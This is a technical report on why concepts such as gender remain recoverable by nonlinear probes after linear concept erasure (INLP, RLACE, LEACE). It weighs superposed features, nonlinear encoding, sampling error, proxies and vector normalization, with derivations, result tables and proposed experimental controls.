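# Why a concept can survive linear erasure: superposed features or nonlinear encoding

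## What linear concept erasure removes, and what superposition means

Linear concept erasure is a family of methods that edit the vectors inside a neural network so that no linear classifier can read a chosen attribute, such as gender, from them. Researchers use it to make automated decisions fairer and to test whether a network relies on the attribute. Nonlinear classifiers can often still recover the attribute after the edit. This may be because many linear features carry it, packed into fewer dimensions than there are features, which is called superposition. Alternatively, the network may store the attribute in a form that no single direction in the vector space reveals. Choosing between these explanations requires defining exactly what the methods remove and what superposition is.

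### Representations and probes

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, and each layer turns that list into another. Each list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and researchers call it an internal representation of the input. GloVe, an early system for representing language, gives each word one fixed vector. BERT, a language model from Google, computes vectors that depend on context, and the vector for a marker at the start of the text is often used to summarize the whole text.

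Gender is the standard test case. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) took the 150,000 most common words in GloVe and selected the 7,500 whose vectors lie furthest towards "he" on the line between "he" and "she", and the 7,500 furthest towards "she". A linear classifier separated the two groups without error, as expected, because the labels came from a direction in the same space. A second dataset avoids this circularity. In 2019, De-Arteaga and colleagues scraped nearly 400,000 short biographies from the web, each with its subject's gender and profession. A linear classifier predicts gender from BERT's summary vector for these biographies with about 99 per cent accuracy.

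A classifier trained on internal vectors in this way is called a probe. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, adds a constant and gives one of two answers depending on whether the result is positive, so the boundary between the answers is flat. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network with one hidden layer, can have curved or broken boundaries. Concept erasure replaces each vector $x$ with an edited vector $r(x)$ from which probes of a stated family can no longer predict the concept. The edit should change as little else as possible, so that a biography's profession, for example, can still be predicted from its edited vector.

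### Erasure by projection: INLP and RLACE

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which works as follows.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Call its weight vector $a$.
2. Delete from every vector its component along $a$, replacing $x$ by $x - \frac{a \cdot x}{a \cdot a}\,a$. Now $a \cdot x = 0$ for every input, so the classifier gives everyone the same answer.
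3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors, delete its direction too, and continue until no linear classifier beats guessing the larger group.

For a two-valued concept, each round removes one dimension, and the combined edit is also a projection, onto the vectors perpendicular to every weight vector found. One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each capture part of the concept. On the GloVe words, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100 per cent to 49.3 per cent. A network with one hidden layer still recovered gender 85.0 per cent of the time, and Ravfogel and colleagues say that the method protects an attribute only against linear classifiers.

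In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) treat the task as a game between two players, called RLACE. One player fits the best linear predictor of the concept. The other chooses a projection that deletes a fixed number of dimensions and makes the prediction as bad as possible. They solve the game approximately by widening the choice of projections to a convex set. On the BERT biography vectors, deleting one direction chosen this way reduced the accuracy of linear gender prediction from 99.3 per cent to 52.5 per cent, about the same as always guessing the larger group.

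A single direction can also be computed directly from the data. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) took the average vector for each gender and removed the direction between the two averages. This one projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

### The LEACE theorem

The reason class averages matter so much came a year later. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, start from a definition. Let $X$ be the representation of a random input and $Z$ its class, written as a list with a 1 in the place of the true class and 0 elsewhere. A linear predictor has the form $\eta(x) = b + Ax$, and a loss function $L$ scores its output against the truth. The representation is linearly guarded if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than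 the best constant guess. Squared error is a convex loss, and so is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. The theorem states that three conditions are equivalent:

- $X$ is linearly guarded with respect to $Z$;
- every class has the same mean vector, $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=j] = \mathbb{E}[X]$ for all $j$;
- every entry of $X$ has zero covariance with every entry of $Z$, so that the cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is zero.

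That equal means imply guardedness follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Apply it within each class:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(b + AX,\, Z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(b + A\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z],\, Z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(b + A\,\mathbb{E}[X],\, Z)\big].$$

The middle expression is the loss after moving every point to the mean of its class. If the class means are all equal, every point moves to the same place, where the predictor outputs a constant. So every linear predictor has at least as high a loss as some constant guess. Conversely, if a constant guess is optimal under cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to $A$ must be zero at $A = 0$. That derivative is proportional to the gap between the mean of a class and the mean of everything outside it. The third condition is equivalent to the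 second because $\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = \mathbb{P}(Z=j)\,(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z=j] - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$.

Linear erasure therefore comes down to making the class means equal. Many maps do that, including the useless one that sends every vector to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the map that does it with the smallest expected squared change to the vectors, among all maps that consist of a matrix multiplication and a shift:

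$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the mean. It then multiplies by $W = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$, where $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of $X$ and $^{+}$ marks the pseudoinverse. This whitens the data, rescaling it to have equal variance in every direction and no correlation between directions. Next, $P$ picks out the part of the whitened data in the subspace spanned by the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, which is the only part correlated with the concept. Finally, $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening, and the subtraction removes the part that $P$ picked out.

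With two classes that subspace is a single line, and the cross-covariance points along the difference between the class means, as EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, shows in a follow-up post. The formula then simplifies. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) uses the version for a single numerical target. Write $\sigma$ for the covariance between representation and target, $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the representation, $\mu$ for its mean and $v$ for the vector $\Sigma^{-1}\sigma$. Then

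$$r(x) = x - \frac{v \cdot (x-\mu)}{v \cdot \sigma}\;\sigma ,$$

so the edit moves each point along $\sigma$ alone, by an amount read off along $v$.

Whitening matters because the vector's entries are correlated. Belrose and colleagues give an example with two entries, $X_1$ and $X_2 = X_1 + Z$, where $X_1$ and the concept $Z$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, independently of each other. Deleting $X_2$ erases the concept with an average squared change to the vector of 2. The formula, with $\sigma = (0,1)$, instead replaces $X_2$ with $X_1$, its best reconstruction from what is unrelated to the concept, which reduces the average squared change to 1. Of the three methods tested on the BERT biographies (LEACE, INLP and RLACE), only LEACE reduced linear gender prediction to chance with a small edit. A profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

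### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem concerns class means, but two classes can have the same mean and very different distributions. In a constructed one-dimensional example, $x$ is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability in class A, and $-3$ or $+3$ with equal probability in class B. Both means are 0, so the covariance with the class is 0, $P$ is 0, and LEACE leaves the data unchanged. A logistic regression fitted to these points has a slope of zero and assigns each class a probability of one half everywhere. A probe that squares its input can classify every point correctly, because $x^2$ is always 1 in class A and 9 in class B.

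The classes in this example differ in variance, the simplest second-moment difference. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem to polynomial predictors. A predictor that is a polynomial of degree $N$ in the entries of $x$ can do no better than a constant if and only if the classes have the same moments up to order $N$. For $N=1$ this means equal means, and for $N=2$ equal means and covariances. LEACE makes the class means equal but doesn't guarantee that higher moments match. Other erasers target nonlinear probes, including kernel versions of the RLACE game such as the one in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022).

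How much information about a concept survives erasure therefore depends on which classifiers are used to extract it. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) measures this with $\mathcal{V}$-information. For a family $\mathcal{V}$ of classifiers, it is the cross-entropy of the best constant guess minus the cross-entropy of the best classifier in the family. In the example above, it is zero for linear classifiers and one bit for quadratic ones. Leftover information, in this sense, is whatever some classifier outside the family that erasure guards against can still extract.

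Their analysis also shows how little nonlinearity it takes. Picture guarded data in four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, where the quadrant determines the gender. A four-way classifier built from linear scores can name the quadrant, and a second linear classifier can read the gender from that name. Taking the highest of four scores is the only nonlinear step. On biography vectors that RLACE had guarded, classifiers with four to eight such labels recovered almost all the gender information. The later layers of a network have far more nonlinearity than that at their disposal. In the astronomy model, LEACE removed a measure of an object's spatial extent, and within one attention layer linear probes could read it again nearly as well as before. (Attention also moves information between positions in the input, so that case does not by itself locate where the surviving information sat.)

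Even against linear classifiers, the guarantee covers only loss. The INLP paper defined guarding by accuracy, which can improve when loss does not. In the one-dimensional example, the rule "class B if $x > 2$" is linear and right 75 per cent of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other. Suppose one class sits at $+1$ nine times in ten and at $-9$ otherwise, and the second class is its mirror image. Both means are zero, yet the sign of $x$ gives the class with 90 per cent accuracy and the AUROC is 0.81. The rare points on the wrong side are so far out that any convex loss penalizes them enough to cancel the gain. A linear rule can therefore beat chance on accuracy after LEACE without contradicting the theorem or proving that the concept is encoded nonlinearly.

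### Features, superposition and interference

Nothing so far says what the vectors consist of. The most influential answer in interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside networks, is additive. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as one variable, for example "mentions a dog" or "is written in French". Each feature $i$ has a value $f_i$ on a given input and a fixed feature direction $w_i$ (no relation to the whitening matrix $W$), and the representation is the sum

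$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\, w_i .$$

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that the internal vectors of trained networks have this form, at least approximately, for the properties people care about. At most $d$ directions can be mutually perpendicular in a space of $d$ dimensions, so if a network represents $n > d$ features, some of their directions must overlap, and the features are in superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, trace the idea to small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022. Their formal definition also requires that some decoder can recover the features' values to a stated accuracy, because otherwise any set of more than $d$ directions would count. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes the resulting representations as linear, non-orthogonal combinations of concepts.

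Overlap has a price. Reading feature $i$ by taking the inner product of $x$ with its own direction, at unit length, gives

$$w_i \cdot x = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j .$$

The second term is interference, the contribution from every other feature that is active on the same input. For example, suppose three features have unit directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has inner product $-\tfrac12$. If only the first feature is active, with positive value $t$, the three readings are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A decoder that sets negative readings to zero, as ReLU does, recovers all three values exactly. If all three features are active with equal strength, the vector is zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

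Superposition therefore works better when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Shi and colleagues show that for $n$ unit directions in $d$ dimensions, the sum of the squared overlaps $(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$ over all ordered pairs of distinct directions is at least $n(n-d)/d$. With 10,000 features in 768 dimensions, the width of the standard BERT model, this bound is about 12 per feature on average. Suppose each feature is independently 0 or 1. If each is active on one input in a thousand, the variance of the interference can be as low as about 0.012, which is a standard deviation of about 0.11 against a signal of 1. If each is active half the time, the variance is at least 3, so the standard deviation is at least 1.7, larger than the signal.

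Erasing one feature can also damage another that overlaps with it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers two features whose unit directions have inner product $\rho$. Deleting the direction of one leaves only $1-\rho^2$ of the other's squared length. A slanted projection can delete one and keep the other whole, but it stretches some vectors by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 2.3 for $\rho = 0.9$. If the two directions are identical or exactly opposite, no linear map can delete one feature and keep the other.

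### Why leftover information looks like a counterexample

Belrose and colleagues leaned on the linear representation hypothesis when they proposed LEACE for deep networks. If networks store features linearly, they reasoned, fundamentally nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary. In its simplest version the hypothesis does lead there, by a short derivation. Suppose gender is one feature, with value $f_g$ and direction $w_g$, and everything else in the vector, $u$, is statistically independent of gender:

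$$x = f_g\, w_g + u .$$

The class means then differ only along $w_g$, provided the average of $f_g$ differs between the classes. The cross-covariance also points along $w_g$, and the matrix part of LEACE, $M = I - W^{+}PW$, maps $w_g$ to zero. This leaves $r(x) = Mu$ plus a constant. Since $u$ is independent of gender, so is $r(x)$. Under these assumptions, $r(x)$ should therefore contain no information about gender for any classifier, linear or nonlinear, to recover.

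Nonlinear probes do recover gender after linear erasure, so an assumption has failed. A natural explanation is that the first assumption is wrong and gender is not, or not only, a direction. Part of it may lie in a spread or a product of variables, as in the one-dimensional example. If so, each case of leftover information is a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

The superposition explanation keeps the hypothesis but gives up the independence of $u$. Gender in a biography shows up in pronouns and first names, and more faintly in proxies such as the profession, the subject's college or a mention of ballet. Each of these may be a linear feature with its own direction $w_i$, and its average may differ between women and men by an amount $\Delta_i$. The gap between the class means is then the vector $\sum_i \Delta_i w_i$, and LEACE removes that one direction. The separate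 features remain, changed so that their average effects cancel in every linear readout, but a nonlinear probe can still detect how they vary and occur together.

This requires only several gender-related features, which could be at right angles to one another. The independence argument above holds however many features share $u$, so overlap among features unrelated to gender leaves no gender information behind. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) observes that a model that linearly represents more concepts than it has dimensions must superpose them. With superposition, the features that reveal gender could therefore far outnumber the dimensions available for deletion. Interference can also hide a feature from linear probes even when a nonlinear decoder reads it well, so Shi and colleagues warn that a low linear-probe score does not show that a feature is absent.

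## How much of a concept survives linear erasure

A small neural network can predict gender from BERT representations of biographies almost as well after linear erasure as before it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) used LEACE, a linear eraser, as a baseline for its own method and trained such a network on the edited vectors. The network's accuracy fell from 99.4 to 98.6 per cent, while always guessing the larger group would give 53.5 per cent. Accuracy falls further for other concepts and models. Part of the accuracy that remains has ordinary causes, and their contribution has to be subtracted before the rest can be attributed to superposition or nonlinear encoding.

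### Scores after erasure

Saillenfest and Lemberger tested LEACE on vectors for the biographies, for GloVe words with a third class of gender-neutral words, and for tweets encoded by DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emoji. The tweets are labelled as African-American or Standard American English, and this serves as the dataset's race label. The probe was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. Each score is an accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

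| Vectors | Concept | Chance | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe words | gender, two classes | 50.0 | 100.0 | 96.3 |
| GloVe words | gender, three classes | 33.3 | 100.0 | 81.1 |
| BERT biographies | gender | 53.5 | 99.4 | 98.6 |
| DeepMoji tweets | race | 50.0 | 88.0 | 84.5 |

Accuracy captures only part of LEACE's effect. Saillenfest and Lemberger also measured description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors and learns a probe along the way. For 100,000 biographies, LEACE raised it from 2,700 to 15,700 bits. Someone who knew only the proportion of women and men would need nearly 100,000 bits. LEACE therefore made gender harder to learn from the vectors, but most of the information remained.

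In the GloVe rows, the labels come from a single direction, so the concept is linear by definition, yet an MLP still recovers it 96.3 per cent of the time after LEACE. A high score after linear erasure therefore does not by itself show that a network stored the label nonlinearly.

The widest survey covers recent language models. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, used linear erasers as baselines on the middle layer of 13 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased gender from the biographies, a safety label from pairs of chatbot responses, and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. For each model and concept they fitted the eraser on 7,200 examples, trained an MLP with 128 hidden units on the same examples, and tested it on 2,400 others. Averaged over the models, the MLP's accuracy after LEACE was 74.3 per cent for gender, 73.2 for safety and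 69.3 for sycophancy, against 53.9, 51.0 and 56.0 for guessing the larger class. Their tables give scores after erasure only; those from before appear in charts. Three of the models show how much the results vary:

| Model | Concept | Larger class | After LEACE | After INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | gender | 53.9 | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | safety | 51.0 | 83.7 | 83.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | sycophancy | 55.1 | 89.6 | 55.4 |
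| Mistral-7B | gender | 53.9 | 85.1 | 83.4 |
| Mistral-7B | safety | 51.0 | 82.5 | 85.3 |
| Mistral-7B | sycophancy | 55.1 | 92.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | gender | 53.9 | 82.2 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | safety | 51.0 | 75.9 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | sycophancy | 55.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |

The INLP column makes the method look slightly better than it is. INLP produces a new set of vectors after every round, and the column shows the round that leaves the least of the erased concept, among those that lower accuracy on a second concept, meant to be kept, by at most ten points. Even with this selection, INLP barely improves on LEACE for gender and safety in the Llama and Mistral models, though it reduces accuracy on sycophancy to the majority rate.

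Less of a concept survives erasure in image representations. Avitan and colleagues erased 40 attributes of celebrity faces, such as baldness or glasses, from the vectors of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. After LEACE, the MLP's accuracy averaged 6.4 points above the majority rate and was within half a point of it for 16 attributes. After INLP, it averaged 5.5 points above the majority rate and fell to that rate for 26 attributes. Each test set held only 300 images, so a single attribute's score has a standard error of up to 3 points.

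Low scores are weaker evidence than high ones, because a probe can fail to find information that is there. For gender in Gemma-3-12B, the MLP scored 53.9 per cent after LEACE, the same as the majority rate. Avitan and colleagues then deleted two more directions from the same vectors, and a newly trained MLP scored 60.6 per cent. A deletion can't add information, so the earlier probe must have missed some. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025) found a clearer case while testing a nonlinear eraser in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Their MLPs scored at chance, but a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw very irregular boundaries, still identified the concept about 80 per cent of the time from the same vectors. After they reduced the number of dimensions, the MLPs did as well as the support vector machine. They therefore report the best of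 ten probes for every eraser. The 13-model averages rest on one briefly trained MLP each, so they are best read as lower limits on what survives.

### Linear signal that small samples leave behind

LEACE makes the class means equal on the examples it is fitted to, but the means can differ on new examples, and a linear probe can use the difference. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, measured this by using separate parts of their data to fit the eraser, train a linear probe and test the probe. On the BERT biographies, the probe predicted gender with 58.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 53.5 per cent for always guessing the majority gender. On a BERT trained further to predict professions, it reached 68.5 per cent.

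The size of the effect follows from a short calculation, which is not taken from the papers cited. Suppose two equally common classes have $n$ examples in total, in coordinates whitened so that each class has variance 1 in each of $d$ directions. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the class means. The eraser is computed from the sample difference, $\hat\delta = \delta + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the sampling error. Each class mean averages $n/2$ examples, so every entry of $\varepsilon$ has variance $2/n + 2/n = 4/n$, and the expected squared length of $\varepsilon$ is $4d/n$.

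The edit moves points only along $\hat\delta$, so the part of $\delta$ perpendicular to $\hat\delta$ survives. In many dimensions $\varepsilon$ is nearly perpendicular to $\delta$, which gives the surviving part a squared length of about

$$|\delta|^2\,\frac{4d/n}{|\delta|^2 + 4d/n}.$$

For a strongly encoded concept, this is close to $4d/n$. If the classes are normally distributed and their means are a distance $D$ apart, the best linear classifier is right with probability $\Phi(D/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here, that probability is about $\Phi(\sqrt{d/n})$.

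For BERT, $d$ is 768 and the usual training set has about 260,000 biographies, so the formula gives 52 per cent for equal classes. With classes of 53.5 and 46.5 per cent, the advantage over guessing the larger one almost disappears. The measured 58.6 per cent is more than sampling error in normally distributed data would produce. Some of the excess may come from scoring by accuracy, which the LEACE guarantee does not cover. The fine-tuned model's 68.5 per cent is even further from the formula's prediction. Naowarat and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the representation more redundant. The network may also treat the biographies it was fine-tuned on differently from new ones, so that an eraser fitted to the old ones works slightly less well on the new ones.

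Linear erasure can fail when the new data contain new classes, as an experiment on speech shows. Naowarat and colleagues fitted LEACE to the speech model HuBERT's representations of 40 speakers and tested it on 40 other people. A linear probe still identified the speaker 54.4 per cent of the time, compared with 2.7 per cent for always guessing the most frequent speaker. When the eraser and the probe were fitted to the same data, and therefore the same speakers, accuracy fell to 2.7 per cent. Fitting the eraser to 1,172 speakers but still deleting 40 dimensions left accuracy at 39.7 per cent. It dropped to 3.7 per cent only after 700 of the 768 dimensions were deleted, which also removed much of the information about which sounds were spoken. More precise estimates of each speaker's mean would not solve the problem, because the differences between 40 people's voices do not span the differences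 between 40 others.

The same formula suggests that small samples could also have affected the results for the 13 language models. Their vectors have between 896 and 5,376 dimensions, and each eraser had 7,200 examples. For a strongly encoded concept, the linear signal left in new data would allow about 64 per cent accuracy in the smallest model and about 80 in the largest. However, Avitan and colleagues trained their probes on the eraser's own examples, where the means are exactly equal, so a probe had no direct way to learn that signal. The scores also do not rise with the number of dimensions. After LEACE, the MLP predicted gender with 70.9 per cent accuracy from the smallest vectors and 70.0 from the largest. Small samples are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the experiment did not test a linear probe on separate data, which would show how much they contribute.

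Combining two laboratories' results on the BERT biographies gives a better comparison. After LEACE, a linear probe trained on separate data predicts gender with 58.6 per cent accuracy, and an MLP does so with 98.6 per cent. The majority rate is 53.5 per cent in both experiments. Linear signal that LEACE did not remove accounts for about 5 of the 45 percentage points by which the MLP exceeds the majority rate.

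### Proxies and conditional leakage

After LEACE erased gender, Saillenfest and Lemberger's MLP still predicted profession with 79.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.0 before. Nurses in the dataset are mostly women and surgeons mostly men, so anyone who can read the profession can guess the gender better than chance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls this imputation. For a binary proxy $W$ and a binary concept $Z$, let $\beta$ be the difference in how often $W=1$ occurs between the two classes of $Z$. Predicting $Z$ from $W$ alone then gives an AUROC of at most $\tfrac12 + |\beta|/2$. No eraser can lower this maximum while leaving $W$ fully readable.

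Profession overlaps with gender in BERT. Naowarat and colleagues took the roughly 27 directions that LEACE would delete to erase profession, and trained a linear probe for gender on those directions alone. The probe was wrong 26.6 per cent of the time, compared with 46.5 per cent for guessing the larger group. Deleting the same directions raised the error rate for predicting gender from 0.9 to 15.1 per cent. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) score such overlap as the share of one concept's readability that disappears when LEACE erases another. They compute the score from a probe's loss. Computed from Naowarat and colleagues' error rates instead, it is 31 per cent for gender when profession is erased and 3 per cent for profession when gender is erased. The asymmetry is unsurprising, since erasing gender deletes one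 direction and erasing 28 professions deletes many.

Proxies also cause what *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls conditional leakage, meaning that the edited vector reveals $Z$ among examples that share the same $W$. Imputation from profession alone could not explain an accuracy of 98.6 per cent, but conditional leakage has no such limit. The paper proves that a linear eraser cannot avoid this leakage while keeping a linear signal for a proxy that is correlated with the concept. The proof for the simplest case takes three steps.

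1. Suppose there is no conditional leakage to linear probes. Then within each value of $W$, both classes of $Z$ have the same mean vector. Call these means $m_0$ for $W=0$ and $m_1$ for $W=1$.
2. The overall mean of class $z$ is a mixture of the two: $m_0 + \pi_z\,(m_1 - m_0)$, where $\pi_z$ is the share of class $z$ with $W=1$.
3. The overall means of the two classes therefore differ by $\beta\,(m_1 - m_0)$. LEACE makes this difference zero. So either $\beta = 0$ and the proxy is uncorrelated with the concept, or $m_1 = m_0$ and no linear probe can read the proxy.

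A constructed example shows how much a nonlinear probe can gain from this. Let each vector have two entries, $Z$ and $W$, both $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let them agree three times in four. LEACE replaces the first entry with a constant and the second with $W - \tfrac12 Z$, the part of $W$ that is uncorrelated with $Z$. This number has four possible values:

| | $Z=+1$ | $Z=-1$ |
|---|---|---|
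| $W=+1$ | $0.5$ | $1.5$ |
| $W=-1$ | $-1.5$ | $-0.5$ |

LEACE has worked as intended, since the mean is now zero for both classes of $Z$. But each value occurs in only one class, so a probe with a few thresholds recovers $Z$ without error. Predicting $Z$ from $W$ alone would have been 75 per cent accurate. Both features are linear and orthogonal, so neither superposition nor nonlinear encoding is involved. LEACE itself added the information about $Z$ to the proxy's entry when it removed the correlation. In real vectors, noise blurs the four values together, so the recovery is less complete.

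*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also reports conditional leakage in practice. It tested LEACE on 85 pairs of face attributes in four vision models and found conditional leakage in every model. The more strongly the two attributes were associated, the more audits of the whole population differed from audits within each group. In chest X-rays, the presence of a chest tube is associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung, because the tube is a common treatment. After LEACE had erased the tube, an attacker who used the edited vectors did worse at detecting it than someone who guessed from the diagnosis alone, which suggests that the erasure worked. However, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

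In the biographies, an MLP could work out the profession from the edited vector and then apply a different rule for gender within each profession. The gap between 73 per cent, the accuracy of the profession directions, and 98.6 per cent therefore does not measure what proxies leave unexplained. Nobody can tell how much of the gap arises this way without looking at each profession separately.

### What fixed-length vectors give away

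Many systems rescale their vectors to length 1 before comparing them. In these systems, a rank-one edit, which changes each vector only along one direction, leaves some information about what it removed. The derivation that follows is also original to this report.

Let every original vector $x$ have length 1. Suppose the edit removes an amount $t$ along a known unit vector $v$ and leaves $Px$, so that $x = Px + tv$. Someone who has $Px$ knows that

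$$|Px + tv|^2 = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t^2 + 2\,(Px\cdot v)\,t + |Px|^2 - 1 = 0 .$$

This is a quadratic equation in $t$ with known coefficients, and its solutions are

$$t = -\,Px\cdot v \;\pm\; \sqrt{(Px\cdot v)^2 + 1 - |Px|^2}\, .$$

The removed number $t$ therefore has two possible values. If $P$ is an orthogonal projection, as in one round of INLP, then $Px\cdot v$ is zero and the two values are $\pm\sqrt{1-|Px|^2}$. The length of the edited vector therefore determines the size of $t$ but not its sign.

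Whether this reveals the class depends on how $t$ is distributed. Suppose $t$ is near 0.2 for women and near 0.6 for men. The squared length of the edited vector is then about 0.96 for women and 0.64 for men, so a probe given only the length can separate them. If $t$ is near $-0.4$ for women and $+0.4$ for men, the squared length is about 0.84 for both, and the probe can't separate them. The length depends on how far $t$ is from zero, not from the midpoint between the classes. Since the vectors of a network often share a large common component, the two classes can easily lie on the same side of zero.

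With LEACE, the two candidates usually differ in size, whereas an orthogonal projection leaves them equal in size and opposite in sign. LEACE moves points along the difference between the class means but uses a different direction to measure how far to move them, so $Px\cdot v$ is usually not zero. If the true value is $t$, the other candidate is $-t - 2\,Px\cdot v$. Someone who knows that the sizes cluster around 0.4 can often tell which candidate is right. When $|Px|$ exceeds 1, which cannot happen with an orthogonal projection, both candidates have the same sign.

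A probe can exploit this without being given $v$, because the squared length is a quadratic function that an MLP can approximate. The probe must be precise, though. In 768 dimensions an average direction holds only 1/768 of a vector's squared length, about 0.0013, so erasing one may change the squared length only in the third decimal place. The same argument applies to BERT's vectors, although they do not have length 1. Each BERT layer ends by fixing the vector's length and then rescaling and shifting each entry by learned constants, and undoing the rescaling and shift restores the equation. The intermediate vectors of Llama-type models have no fixed length, so the large leftovers there must have another cause. Longer runs of INLP also weaken the effect, because after 35 rounds the equation has 35 unknowns and determines only their combined length.

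### Controls for the leftover

We can test for each of these ordinary causes. A nonlinear score needs a theory of how the network stores the concept only if the score survives the following tests.

- **Held-out fitting.** Fit the eraser on one set of examples, train the probes on a second and test them on a third. By the formula above, keeping the linear signal below 51 per cent takes about 1,600 examples per dimension, or 1.2 million for BERT. Fitting the eraser on all the data at once causes the opposite error. If the means are equal overall, any difference in the training half comes with a reversed difference in the test half, and a linear probe can score below chance.
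- **A linear probe at chance.** Train it on the second set, because on the eraser's own examples it is at chance by construction. Score it by loss as well as accuracy. If it still beats a constant guess, its score is the baseline for the nonlinear probe.
- **Matched proxies.** Compare women and men within one profession, and fit the eraser again within that profession. Without the refit, the comparison picks up conditional leakage of the kind in the two-entry example. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* offers a version of LEACE that equalizes the means within every group with a single projection. Matching works only for proxies that someone has labelled. A hobby or a former college that no one recorded can still carry gender, and many such features are what the superposition explanation proposes.
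- **A norm-only probe.** Give a probe nothing except the length of the edited vector and its component along the deleted direction. If it beats chance, rescale the edited vectors to a common length. Rescaling can make the class means unequal again, so the eraser has to be refitted afterwards.
- **Shuffled labels.** Assign the labels at random and repeat the whole procedure, including the erasure. A score above chance on the test set means that near-copies of training examples have found their way into it. Where one person contributes many examples, as in speech, all of them should receive the same random label.

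The 98.6 per cent result for gender in BERT comes closest to passing. Naowarat and colleagues' linear probe scored only 5 points above the majority rate on separate data, so linear signal cannot account for about 40 points of that result. But Saillenfest and Lemberger did not match professions or test the vectors' length, so proxies and normalization could explain some of those points.

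## The case that superposed features carry the leftover

According to the superposition explanation, the leftover comes from many small linear features, including proxies that no one has recorded, which stay in the vector after LEACE makes their combined averages equal. The strongest form of the explanation adds that a nonlinear probe can still read these features one by one if it can filter out the interference between them.

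### Why spreading a concept protects it

The core of this argument is sound, and a short derivation, original to this report, shows when it holds. Let $f = (f_1,\dots,f_n)$ be the feature values of an input, and let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, so that $x = Df$. With $\Delta_i$ again the difference between the two classes in the average of feature $i$, LEACE removes exactly the direction $D\Delta$. Two inputs $f$ and $f'$ therefore end up with the same edited vector if and only if

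$$D(f - f') = t\,D\Delta \quad\text{for some number } t.$$

Suppose no input has more than $k$ active features. Any two inputs then differ in at most $2k$ features. If gender shifts the averages of more than $2k$ features, $\Delta$ has more than $2k$ nonzero entries, so $f - f'$ cannot be a multiple of it unless the two inputs are identical. If the feature directions are at right angles, LEACE then gives different inputs different edited vectors, and some nonlinear function recovers every feature value from the edited vector. When the directions overlap, different inputs still get different edited vectors for almost every choice of directions in more than $2k$ dimensions, although noise can make them hard to tell apart.

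In a simple example, ten hints of gender each appear in 70 per cent of women's biographies and 30 per cent of men's, independently within each gender. The genders are equally common, and each hint has its own direction at right angles to the others, with an entry of 1 if the hint is present and 0 if it is absent. Counting hints and going with the majority gives the right gender 90.1 per cent of the time. Because every hint shifts by the same amount between genders, LEACE subtracts the average of the ten entries from each entry (and adds a constant, which can be ignored). A biography with three hints then has three entries at 0.7 and seven at $-0.3$, while one with seven hints has seven entries at 0.3 and three at $-0.7$.

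The two classes now have the same mean and covariance matrix, so neither a linear nor a quadratic probe can lower its loss. They still differ in the skew of their entries, a third moment. An entry above 0.5 occurs only when fewer than half of the hints are present, and a network with ten hidden units can detect such an entry. The edit merges only biographies with no hints and biographies with all ten. These make up 2.8 per cent of the data, and the best nonlinear accuracy falls only to 88.7 per cent.

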